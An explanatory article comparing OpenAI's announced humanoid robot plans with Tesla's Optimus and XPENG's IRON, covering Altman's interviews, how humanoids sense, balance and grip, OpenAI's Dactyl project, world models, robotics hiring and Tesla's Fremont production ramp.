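# OpenAI's planned humanoid robot compared with Tesla Optimus, XPENG IRON and other humanoids

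## What OpenAI has announced and how a humanoid robot works

A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach, usually with two arms, two hands and two legs. The usual argument for this shape is that doors, keyboards and hand tools already fit the human body, so a robot with similar proportions can use them without the room being rebuilt. Global shipments rose 272 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Koetsier (2026) in *OpenAI Is Making A Humanoid Robot*.

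OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, plans to enter the humanoid robot market, but as of December 2026 it has no public prototype. Two electric-car makers that the press compares it with are further along. Tesla, in the United States, has begun producing its Optimus robot, although humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, drawing on Forbes, reported that Tesla had not yet shipped any to customers. XPENG, in China, has a production line for its IRON humanoid, and bdnews24.com's *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) described an IRON walking off the line under its own power. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's humanoid comes from a few remarks by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Later reports blurred the dates and wording of those remarks.

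### What Altman said, and when

In January 2026, OpenAI asked US manufacturers for proposals to supply motors and other components for a push into robotics, consumer devices and data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). Altman had not yet talked about the company's interest in robot hardware.

Around the end of May, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI's robotics team was hiring engineers to "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society". *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026) reported the post on May 31. Altman's plan starts with robots that help skilled workers build infrastructure and leads, in the longer term, to "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". He also said the team had grown out of OpenAI's research on world simulation (models that predict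 how a scene will develop), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The passages Ticong quoted refer to robots in general, without specifying a shape.

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath: "We will definitely do a humanoid. We will do other form factors as well." Asked whether OpenAI was developing humanoids or machines for data centers, he replied "Both". Accounts disagree about where this was published. Mossalgue, in *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*, credits an interview in TIME on August 26, while humanoid.guide and bdnews24.com credit Sources, a podcast that Heath hosts. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, wrote up interviews with OpenAI's leaders for TIME on August 26, and eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* lists humanoid robots among the ambitions in that article. Sources' *Trailer* announced a launch episode with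 Altman for September 1, with robots among the topics. Most likely, TIME carried the plan first and the quoted answers come from the podcast, since humanoid.guide presents them as a question and a reply.

On the same podcast, Altman said he expected robots to work in industry and infrastructure before they work in homes. He called the robot's physical design "less important than really figuring out the brain that makes the robot work".

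The 2027 date comes from a different interview. Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, interviewed Altman in San Francisco on Friday, September 11, for the podcast *Fortune 500: Titans and Disruptors of Industry* (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*). Fortune published the interview the next day. The accompanying article, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), covered the dangers of AI and the timing of OpenAI's stock market listing but didn't mention the robot. On September 13, a Russian article reported the promise of an impressive demonstration in its headline, *«Мы покажем что-то впечатляющее». Глава OpenAI анонсировал человекоподобного робота собственной разработки* (Dexter, 2026). bdnews24.com quotes Altman in English as saying "I think we'll have a cool demo in 2027", followed by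 a caution that humanoids would not be common on the streets for several more years.

That sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to much. "I think" makes it an expectation, and "a cool demo" doesn't specify what the robot will do, who will be allowed to watch, or how complete the robot will be.

News outlets covered the story again in October. On October 17, Engadget published *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (Parvez, 2026), with a summary line that contrasted Altman's view of the "brain" with the fact that Tesla and XPENG were already working on humanoids. 凤凰网 published a Chinese account, *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑”* (2026), on October 18, and bdnews24.com published its report on October 20. Both repeat what Altman told Heath and Shontell weeks earlier, and neither adds a new statement from him. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) introduced errors by merging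 the two interviews into a single "Sources" podcast, which it attributed to Fortune and Shontell, and by turning Altman's expectation into a debut "slated for 2027". Before October, Dexter's headline had already called the robot a competitor to Optimus, and the Star-Telegram had discussed OpenAI's entry as a threat to investors' confidence in Tesla.

As of early December, the September remark still appears to be OpenAI's latest public indication of the humanoid's timing.

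OpenAI has not disclosed a prototype, delivery schedule, production target or manufacturing partner, according to humanoid.guide, again citing Forbes. It also has not disclosed the robot's design, first application or first customer, or said whether it would assemble the robot itself. 凤凰网 added that OpenAI has given no price, subscription plan, release date or robot-specific privacy policy. Reporters have described earlier-stage equipment. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*, summarizing Business Insider, described a San Francisco laboratory where around 100 data collectors teach a robotic arm household tasks as part of the humanoid effort.

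### How a humanoid picks up a cup

Altman's separation of the "brain" from the rest of the robot is easier to judge if you know what the parts do. 凤凰网 gave the example of lifting a mug of coffee. The robot has to recognize the mug, find the handle, estimate a grip and lift with suitable force, and a mistake spills the coffee. The account below follows this task through the robot's parts, using round numbers for illustration rather than figures from any particular model.

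**Sensing.** Cameras, usually in the head, supply images of the table. An encoder in each joint reads the joint's angle, an inertial sensor in the torso measures tilt and acceleration, and touch or force sensors in the fingers register contact. Software combines these readings into a running estimate of where every part of the body is and how fast it is moving. Engineers call this state estimation, and OpenAI lists it as a duty in a job advertisement for a robot control engineer. Small errors in the estimate can affect the robot's grasp. If the mug is 70 centimeters from the camera and the estimate of the head's angle is wrong by one degree, the robot misjudges the mug's position by about 1.2 centimeters, which is enough for a finger to hit the handle instead of passing through it.

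**Joints to coordinate.** A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, such as bending one finger joint. An elbow that only bends has one, and a human-like shoulder has three. An arm needs at least six to place its hand at any point within reach and at any angle, three for position and three for orientation. Many humanoid arms have seven, as a human arm does, and the extra one lets the elbow move around an obstacle while the hand stays in place. Hands add many more, so a maker's total is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the fingers.

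In many current humanoids, the part closest to what Altman calls the brain is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Given the instruction "pick up the cup", the latest images and the current joint angles, the network computes a short sequence of joint targets, perhaps covering the next second. For a robot with 30 degrees of freedom and 50 targets per second for each, a one-second sequence contains 1,500 numbers. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, and the network computes the next one from new camera images.

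Older robot software used separate programs to label the mug, choose a grasp and plan a path for the arm. A VLA can go from images to movements without a separate program for each stage. This makes it more flexible with mugs that nobody described in advance, but harder to inspect when it fails, because there may be no intermediate output such as "handle, left side" to check. Long runs of movements are smooth and allow for a slow network, but the robot spends more time acting on an old picture. If someone nudges the mug in the meantime, the hand closes where the mug used to be.

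The network learns from examples, which often come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot from a distance. The operator moves the robot's arms through the task, for instance with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the images and joint movements together. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given image comes close to what the operator did. Mossalgue notes that Figure, a US humanoid maker, reported using roughly 500 hours of teleoperated behavior for Helix, the model it announced in February 2025. Teleoperation also lets a person take over when the robot gets stuck. The network can also practice in simulation. In a project called Dactyl, OpenAI trained a robotic hand in simulated scenes to handle real objects, and later applied the method to a Rubik's Cube.

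A large network may need a tenth of a second or more for each computation. To stay upright, a two-legged robot that has started to tip needs some corrections sooner than that, so a faster controller makes them, typically running hundreds of times a second. Figure described this kind of division for Helix, with slower processing of images and language and faster motor control. Makers divide the work between the two layers differently, and the faster layer may itself be a trained network.

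Reaching for a mug shifts a robot's balance. When a 60-kilogram robot swings a 4-kilogram arm from hanging down to pointing straight ahead, the arm's center of mass moves about 30 centimeters forward, which moves the whole robot's center of mass 2 centimeters. A full mug of 0.6 kilograms at the end of the arm adds roughly another 0.6 centimeters. A robot standing still stays up only while its center of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet, so the controller leans the torso back or shifts the hips as the arm extends. If the robot is also walking, the controller must account for momentum and has a smaller margin for error.

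For each joint, a simple and widespread rule turns a target into effort:

torque = *k* × (target angle − measured angle) − *d* × (speed of the joint)

Torque is turning force. The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper so that it does not overshoot. This rule alone lets the arm sag under gravity. Holding the outstretched arm and mug up takes about 15 newton-meters at the shoulder, of which the arm accounts for nearly 12. With a spring constant *k* of 100 newton-meters per radian, the rule produces that torque only after the shoulder has sagged by 0.15 radians, or almost 9 degrees, which lowers a mug at the end of a 60-centimeter arm by 9 centimeters. A stiffer spring reduces the sag but makes accidental collisions more forceful. Controllers therefore usually calculate the pull of gravity on the arm and add that torque in advance.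 This works well as long as the estimate of the load is right, but if the mug turns out to be empty, it will rise too fast.

**Producing the force.** All these commands go to the actuators, the units that move the joints. Each actuator combines a motor with gears or a screw, sensors and cooling. Electric motors of a convenient size spin fast but produce little turning force (torque), while a shoulder needs to turn slowly with high torque. Gears reduce the speed and increase the torque. With a 50-to-1 gear, a motor that delivers 0.5 newton-meters at 3,000 turns a minute can drive a joint with up to 25 newton-meters at 60 turns a minute, minus friction losses. That is enough to hold up the outstretched arm, with some reserve. Even when the arm holds the mug still, current keeps flowing and heating the motor's windings, so a robot that holds a tray for several minutes may reach its temperature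 limit long before its strength limit.

The gears have to be compact and almost free of play, because any looseness at the shoulder grows into a wobble at the fingertips. Makers often use harmonic drives, in which a thin, flexible toothed ring gives a large gear reduction in a small space, or roller screws, which convert a motor's rotation into a straight push. Few suppliers make these parts precisely enough. Actuators account for 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's materials, according to a McKinsey estimate that humanoid.guide cites from Forbes. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* describes a program covering mechanical and electrical design, firmware, controls and testing, so the company evidently expects to do some of this work itself.

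A robot hand needs many actuators but has very little room for them. Designers can put them in the palm and fingers, where they have to be tiny, or in the forearm, where they can be larger but must move the fingers with cables that stretch and wear.

When the fingers hold the full mug by its sides, only friction supports its weight of about 5.9 newtons. With two opposite contacts and a friction coefficient of 0.5, each side has to press with at least 5.9 newtons. If the mug is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.25, each side has to press with about 12 newtons. Cameras are poor at judging the grip needed, because the fingers cover the contact points and a wet glaze looks much like a dry one. Touch sensors help by detecting the small vibrations or shifts in pressure that come with the start of a slip, and the controller then tightens the grip. The controller cannot squeeze hard every time,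 because a force that suits a wet ceramic mug may crush a paper cup.

Then the arm lifts the mug, the load on the shoulder rises, and the hips shift to compensate. The cycle of images and joint targets continues until the mug is in the requested place. If the coffee spills, there could be several causes, which can look the same on video. The VLA may have misjudged the position of the handle, the balance controller may have reacted late, a hot shoulder motor may have lost torque, or a worn cable may have let one finger lag behind the others.

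## OpenAI's view: the robot's intelligence is the hard part

When a humanoid spills the coffee, the fault may lie in the network that chose the movement or in the motors and cables that carried it out. Altman is betting that the network is harder to get right. This is a model-first strategy: it treats the AI that controls the robot as the main problem and the body as secondary. His case for it has roughly four steps:

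1. A human shape suits a world that people have built for themselves.
2. The design of the body matters less than the model that runs it.
3. OpenAI is unusually good at building models.
4. OpenAI can therefore start on bodies years after its competitors and still catch up.

Altman made the first two points on Heath's podcast, according to humanoid.guide. The last two are a reconstruction, but they are close to what he told Bill Gates in early 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI had "started robots too early" and came to see that it needed intelligence first. On that view, OpenAI was building the most important part of the robot during its years of work on language models.

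Door handles and hand tools are a reason to give a robot hands and a human's reach, but a weaker reason to give it legs, since wheels work well on a flat factory floor. Altman himself says that OpenAI will build other shapes too.

The second step confuses importance with difficulty. In the quoted podcast remarks, Altman compares how *important* the body and the brain are, but Parvez summarizes him as comparing how *difficult* they are. A company could believe that all good robot bodies will end up much alike, so that the best model wins, and still need years to make a good body. Tesla took roughly five years from announcing Optimus to producing it. So the fourth step doesn't follow from the first three unless the company also has a quick way to get a body, either by buying one or by hiring people who can build one.

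### The hand that solved a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI has tried a model-first approach before, in the Dactyl project. In May 2017 it began trying to get a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. It bought the five-fingered hand from the Shadow Robot Company and put most of its own effort into the training. The project is still the most detailed public evidence of how OpenAI works with robots.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which an ordinary solving program worked out which faces to turn and a neural network controlled the hand. At each step, the network had to either turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top. About 12 times a second, it received the positions of the fingertips and the cube and chose a small movement for each of the hand's 20 driven joints.

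The network learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It earned points for getting closer to the next step and 5 more for completing it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. It practiced entirely in simulation, accumulating about 13,000 years of experience over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

A simulated cube never behaves exactly like a real one, so a network trained in only one simulation tends to fail on the real hand. OpenAI therefore varied the simulation automatically. Training began in a single simulated world, with values measured on the real hand. The software then set one property at a time, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range and tested the network there. It widened the range a little if the network did well and narrowed it if the network did badly. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 meters per second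 squared (the real value is 9.8) and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimeters.

No fixed sequence of finger movements works in all of those worlds, but the network had a memory and adjusted during each attempt. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Akkaya and colleagues could also read the cube's approximate size from the network's memory with more than 80 percent accuracy, although they had not trained it to store the size.

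OpenAI tested each network ten times on the real hand, using the same randomly chosen scramble, which takes 43 steps. To save labor, the researchers started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it.

| Training | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps completed | Got at least halfway | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by people, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
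| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI announced that the hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time, and 20 percent of the time for the hardest scrambles. The 60 percent is how often the hand got halfway through the test, which corresponds to solving a cube that needs 15 face turns. The 20 percent is two successes in ten attempts, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

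Both figures also depend on a cube with built-in electronics. When cameras alone tracked the cube, the hand never finished. The hand worked inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips, equipment that a humanoid in somebody's kitchen won't have.

Roboticists were still impressed. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT said she was "kind of amazed" by the project's 2018 result, in which the hand turned a plain block, and wouldn't have expected it to work, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*. *Cube Controversy* collects the objections of critics of the 2019 result, who pointed out that a conventional program worked out the solution, that the cube contained sensors and that the hand could do nothing else. The use of a conventional program seems to me the weakest objection to the robotics.

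Akkaya and colleagues said openly that a program supplied the solution, and the hard part was always controlling the fingers. The third complaint matters more for a humanoid, which needs to do many tasks.

Dactyl partly supports the model-first view, because better training made the same robot hand far more capable. Using the older block task, Akkaya and colleagues trained two networks for the same time with the same settings and changed only how they varied the simulation. On the real hand, the network trained with automatically set ranges averaged 13.3 block rotations in a row, against 2.7 for the one with ranges set by people.

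The hardware mattered too. When the team reran its 2018 network on the updated equipment, the average fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because the setup had changed since the network was trained. The hand also kept wearing out. Enlarging a pulley in the wrist more than tripled the life of a tendon (a cable that moves a joint), and better tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times as long.

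The dates also show how much of the work lay outside the simulation. OpenAI's network solved the cube in simulation in July 2017, after two months, but didn't solve it with a real hand until October 2019. Irpan (2019), discussing the result, called robot hardware "terrible to work with" and said hands are especially bad because they have many more degrees of freedom than simple grippers.

A different body might have made the problem easier. In a comment under a 2021 news article on OpenAI's robotics work, someone signing as Oliver Brock, the name of a Berlin roboticist who works on soft hands, linked to videos of a robot doing similar manipulation without learning or data. The comment includes no success rates, so it doesn't show which approach is better. But it points to a weakness in the second step of Altman's argument, because a well-designed hand can reduce the intelligence a task requires.

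### Why OpenAI closed the team

Sources date the end of OpenAI's first robotics team to either 2020 or 2021. OpenAI made the decision in October 2020, and the public learned of it in July 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had worked on the hand, mentioned it on a podcast. A spokesperson then told VentureBeat that the company had decided "last October" to stop, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021).

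Zaremba's main reason was that robots had to produce their own data, while text and images were plentiful. He said the team had expected to get very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning, but that some components were missing for the larger goal of general AI (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). The spokesperson added that other methods, such as learning from human feedback, were bringing faster progress.

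Altman's later account puts more weight on the equipment. He told Gates that the team had been dealing with "bad simulators and breaking tendons", which distracted from the company's other work. The two accounts are compatible, because a hand that keeps breaking is also a poor source of data. Altman concluded that intelligence had to come first, but someone could also conclude from the broken tendons that OpenAI had needed a better hand.

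Zaremba also thought robotics might become promising again once video models were powerful enough, although they needed far more computing power than text models.

### The return, by way of video

OpenAI was recruiting for robotics again by the spring of 2024. According to OODA Loop, Forbes reported at the time that a new robotics group had existed for about two months. *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) quoted job listings for researchers who would train models to "unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots". This was a purely model-first strategy, in which OpenAI supplied the intelligence and other companies, such as Figure, built the robots.

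The plan then widened to include hardware. In January 2025 OpenAI filed a trademark application that named humanoid robots, and it slowly assembled a team afterwards, according to Built In. Altman traces the current team to the world simulation research led by Aditya Ramesh, which involves the kind of model Zaremba was waiting for. Ramesh had earlier led work on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. His program also took in the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video app, after the company shut the app down, according to The Decoder. It is unclear how the people hired in 2024 fit into this history.

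A video generator is useful to a robot maker because it has to predict what a scene will look like next. A world model does this while taking the robot's own actions into account:

predicted next scene = *f*(current scene, robot's action)

For Dactyl, engineers built the function *f* by hand. Their simulated cube had 26 pieces and 66 degrees of freedom, and they had to shave the pieces' edges by 1.425 millimeters before the cube turned as easily as a real one. Nobody can build such a simulation by hand for every object in a house. A world model learns *f* from recordings instead, so in principle the same model can cover cubes, mugs and laundry.

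A robot maker can train a control network inside such a model, as OpenAI trained Dactyl's in a simulator. The robot can also use the model to plan, trying several movements in it and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. Engineers can test a new control network in the model first, so that early failures don't damage real objects.

Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues (2025), at Meta, tested the planning approach in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements, first using more than a million hours of internet video and then less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The software received pictures of the goal, searched for movements whose predicted result resembled the pictures, carried out the first movement and planned again. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the arms picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent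 of attempts and a box in 65 percent.

This is encouraging for the model-first view, since the model learned mostly from ordinary video and very little from robots. But the robots were arms fixed in place, with simple grippers, and planning each movement took about 16 seconds, which is too long for a humanoid carrying a mug while walking.

World models also have weaknesses that more video may not fix. Errors add up over a long prediction. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error that matters, a prediction of 100 steps stays right only about 37 percent of the time. A control network that practices in a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by relying on a grip that holds only in the prediction. Video also doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

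OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable robot experiment from its new team, so using its video research to build a working humanoid is still only a plan.

### What OpenAI is hiring for

The job listings are more concrete, and much of the work they describe is on hardware. Startup Fortune counted 11 OpenAI robotics openings in San Francisco in mid-June 2026, according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids*. By mid-August OpenAI's careers page listed 22, plus one for a commercial lawyer specializing in robotics. Forbes counted 19 in September. These counts are a poor measure of the team's size, because a listing disappears whether the company fills the job or drops it.

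Judging by their titles, 12 of the 22 openings in August were about making a physical machine, though this sorting is rough. Ten of those were for work on the body, including three actuator engineers, a thermal simulation engineer and a mechanical engineer for "soft goods", which usually means fabric and padded parts. The other two, an inventory manager and a commodity manager, dealt with parts and supply. Of the remaining ten openings, four involved collecting or processing data, four involved models, simulation and other software, and two were for a field engineer and a safety engineer.

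OpenAI also wants to design parts that it could try to buy instead. One job listing, *Actuator Design Engineer* on Built In, is for an engineer to lead the development of "custom electromechanical actuators" from the first concept to integration in the robot. OpenAI's *Mechanical Design Engineer, Motor Design & Prototyping* covers the motor's stator and rotor, its fixed and turning parts. That engineer would work out how to stack the metal sheets and wind the wire, then write instructions that let technicians repeat a successful build. The program manager for actuators has to take them to what OpenAI calls "production readiness", including manufacturing and supply.

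Other listings are for jobs that link the robots to the AI models. OpenAI wants its control engineer to debug and tune robots on site five days a week. The Rundown AI describes a listing for someone to run data collection facilities and manage their operators, equipment and downtime, but cautions that the listing doesn't show how large the program is.

All this fits poorly with the claim that the body is secondary. If good bodies were easy to get, OpenAI could buy them, as it bought the Shadow hand, and would not need to wind its own motors.

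The most convincing way to reconcile the two is to read job listings as a sign of what a company lacks. OpenAI already employs many people who can train large models, and some of them can move to robotics without the company advertising a job, but it had little reason to employ gear designers before. The robotics page also listed only 23 of the company's 734 openings. So a majority of hardware jobs on that page doesn't mean that OpenAI spends most of its effort, or even most of its robotics effort, on hardware.

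Timing is another possible explanation. Asked about hiring for consumer devices and chips in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman said that hardware has much longer cycle times. If the same is true of robots, a company that expects its model to be ready in a few years has to start on the motors now, even if it considers the model the harder problem. Owning the robots would also give OpenAI training data.

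These explanations help defend the claim that the brain is harder. They give less support to the idea that OpenAI can enter late and still compete, because long hardware cycles favor whoever started first. In its motor listing, OpenAI asks for "repeatable low-volume builds", which would be enough for a demo in 2027 but far short of production-line volumes. Some of the motors may not be for a humanoid, since OpenAI says in the same listing that its team is exploring "a broad range of robotic form factors".

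## Tesla's view: design the whole machine and build it at car-factory scale

Tesla's strategy is vertical integration, in which one company makes both the robot's AI and its body, often including the actuators. Tesla has already installed most of a production line designed to build a million robots a year, while OpenAI is advertising for an engineer who can build motors in small batches.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this case on an investor call in July 2026, which AllMind (2026) transcribed. Musk agrees with Altman that the AI is hard, and said nobody had yet built a humanoid that can do a task after just hearing a request or seeing a video. But he also stressed the mechanics and manufacturing, and expects Optimus to be harder to scale up than anything Tesla has made. Tesla claims to have something to help with each of these problems: driving software, chips of its own design,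 mass-production experience, and enough capital to keep going while the robots earn nothing.

### Parts that nobody makes in large enough numbers

When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, side mirrors and windshields from other carmakers' suppliers. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said in July. Tesla therefore had to build one or make the parts itself. He added that production gets harder to increase as the share of new parts rises, and that every part in Optimus is new.

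A million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic drives (compact gears used in many robot joints), about six times current world production, according to 克雷西's (2026) account of Tesla's December 3 shareholder meeting, *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*. At 14 per robot, a year's world output of about 2.3 million drives would be enough for roughly 167,000 robots.

Shortages of other parts can hold up the line in the same way. Optimus has around 10,000 parts, and Musk told investors in October that output depends on the weakest link in their supply, as 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reported. As a formula:

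robots per week = the smallest value, across all parts, of (weekly supply of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot)

With 14,000 harmonic drives a week, Tesla can build 1,000 robots, even if it has enough motors for 5,000.

Taken literally, "no supply chain" is an exaggeration, because other companies make harmonic drives and Tesla has outside suppliers for Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a September report by the technology news site The Information that those suppliers were struggling to hold quality at volume. The gear figures support the narrower claim that existing suppliers are nowhere near ready for a million robots a year. That is a good reason for Tesla to make parts in-house if it needs a million robots, but a much weaker one if it needs a few thousand, so its case for making its own parts rests partly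 on a forecast of demand.

Musk's argument also implies a smaller advantage for Tesla. Tesla (2026) reports producing 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, or more than 35,000 a week, so it knows how to lay out a production line, inspect parts and train workers. But a carmaker's skill also depends heavily on its suppliers and their tooling, and Tesla's won't help much if every part of the robot is new.

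Tesla plans to build the next version, Optimus 4, at a dedicated factory in Austin, Texas, with a target of 10 million robots a year, and to make more of the parts in-house, including some circuit boards, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

### The current robot and its human-like hands

The robot now on the line is the third version, Optimus V3. Musk said it weighs 70 kilograms and must not break down, because a failed robot has no wheels and people have to carry it away "like a body". When Tesla announced the project in 2021, it gave a height of 173 centimeters and a weight of 57 kilograms.

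Musk said the new hand is meant to match and later exceed human dexterity, but he didn't say how many joints it has. Tesla's 2022 prototype had 11 degrees of freedom in each hand, and a hand the company showed in late 2024 had 22. Neither number necessarily applies to the V3.

Tesla copies the human hand closely to help with training, as well as to let the robot use door handles and tools. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in July that a robot with human form and function can learn from watching people. For example, software can use video of a factory worker pushing a cable into a socket to estimate how far each finger bends. If the robot's hand has similar joints and proportions, those angles are already close to the commands it needs. Most of that information is useless for a two-fingered gripper, so an engineer or a training process has to find another way to do the task.

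The shape of the hand determines which recordings the AI can learn from, so a company that buys a finished hand also accepts limits on its training data. This is probably the best argument for designing the body and the AI together, but a human-like hand is much harder to build than a gripper.

### What the Fremont line has produced

By the spring, Tesla had announced its plan for a robot line in Fremont, California. Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* relayed the company's first-quarter report, which gave the line a designed capacity of one million robots a year. The line would replace production of the Model S and Model X, then Tesla's two oldest car models still being made. Tesla stopped making both in early May. In its second-quarter report, it said that construction for Optimus had begun and that it expected production later in the year.

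On October 21, 2026, Tesla announced in its third-quarter report that Optimus production had started. It gave the status as "Early Ramp" and said it had built humanoids to production quality for the first time, but that the hardware and the manufacturing process still needed further rounds of changes. 易 noted that Tesla left the capacity column for Optimus blank and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. Tesla did publish capacities for its car lines, such as more than 550,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars a year at Fremont (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*).

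The only output figures come from The Information's September report, and they appear to conflict with Tesla's account. According to the report, Tesla was building hundreds of robots two months before it announced the start of production. Tesla may count those robots as test builds.

| Period | Robots per week | Share of the designed rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | A few dozen | Well under 1% | The Information |
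| August 2026 | Several hundred | Roughly 2–4% | The Information |
| End of 2026 (managers' aim) | More than 1,000 | More than 5% | The Information |
| Designed rate, at least a year away | About 20,000 | 100% | Musk |

Musk gave the last figure on the October 21 call with investors. He said Tesla would need at least a year to reach it because parts of the design were still changing, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. To get from 1,000 robots a week to 20,000 in one year, Tesla would have to double its output every 12 weeks. In July, however, Musk compared the ramp to an S-curve with a long, flat beginning, so most of the growth would have to come late.

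Quality problems could slow the increase in production as much as supply problems. The Information described misaligned parts on the assembly line. If one part in 100,000 is defective, a robot with 10,000 parts has an almost 10 percent chance of containing at least one. At 20,000 robots a week, workers would have to find and repair about 1,900 robots every week.

Tesla keeps most of the robots it has built so far for testing, training and data collection. Some work in its factories, but in supervised areas and on tasks that engineers have programmed individually. The Information also reported that Tesla doesn't plan to sell the V3. The commercial version will have to pass stricter tests of durability and reliability. This makes "production quality" hard to interpret, because Tesla's report describes the current process as good enough for a commercial product, but customers will apparently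 get a different robot from the one it now produces.

Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial work that is dangerous, repetitive or continuous. He told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. A year earlier he had planned to unveil the V3 in February or March 2026 and to have the million-robot line by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

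At the December 3 shareholder meeting, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026). This may be no more ambitious than his October remarks. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, pointed out that Musk gave the same window in October and didn't say how many robots it would involve. Without a number, "at scale" could mean 2,000 robots a week or 20,000.

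### Three unsolved problems

Musk said Tesla has to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and the robot's durability before it delivers to anyone else. He expects to have solved all three around the end of 2027, when he also expects deliveries to begin. That leaves almost no time between finishing the design and shipping the robot, so a delay in any of the three would delay deliveries.

The hand is the main hardware difficulty. When an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing, an Optimus engineer mentioned the hand and its custom gears, whose reliability still worries Tesla. Most of the rest of the electromechanical design has settled, according to 易.

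Musk said the fingers are difficult partly because they have to be soft enough for delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and a robot's skin doesn't heal. A soft, grippy surface lets the robot hold a mug without squeezing hard, but soft materials tend to wear faster. As a worn fingertip loses friction, the robot has to press harder, which puts more load on the finger's gears and wears them out sooner.

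Musk also said that the robot must not wear out after a month of use. This is difficult for a machine with so many joints, as a rough calculation shows. If a pair of hands has 40 moving joints, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and one failure stops the robot, it will stop every 25 days on average. For the robot to average a year between failures, each joint would have to be nearly 15 times as reliable. Continuous work makes this harder, since a robot that grasps something every 10 seconds, day and night, closes its hand about 260,000 times a month.

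The September report described the hands as fragile, so Tesla already has this problem. At the December meeting, Musk again named durable, dexterous hands and reliable electromechanical systems as the biggest technical obstacles, according to 克雷西. He also said that mass production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype. He has an interest in saying so because Tesla has the biggest production line, but the problems at Fremont fit the claim.

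### Driving software, and an academy for robots

Tesla wants to reuse its approach to self-driving cars for the robot's AI. Its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), uses a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering, braking and acceleration. Elluswamy said that Optimus follows the same "pixels in, controls out" strategy and that the same team works on both. He said an owner will give the robot a task the way a driver types in an address, and the robot will complete it without further help.

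The comparison holds for the engineering around the network, such as processing huge amounts of video, training large models and running them on a small computer inside the machine. It is weaker for the task itself, because a car has only a few controls while a humanoid has dozens of joints to coordinate. A robot's hand also has to touch things with the right force, whereas a car has to avoid contact. Elluswamy said in July that he was very confident, but in October Musk said that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's architecture. The driving software has evidently not carried over without major changes.

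Another difference is the supply of data. Tesla can collect recordings from the cars that millions of customers drive, but it has no comparable fleet of robots at work. To make up for this, Elluswamy said, Optimus learns by watching workers in Tesla's factories and from internet videos of people doing tasks at work and at home. A dedicated team adds a relatively small number of high-quality demonstrations for the later stages of training.

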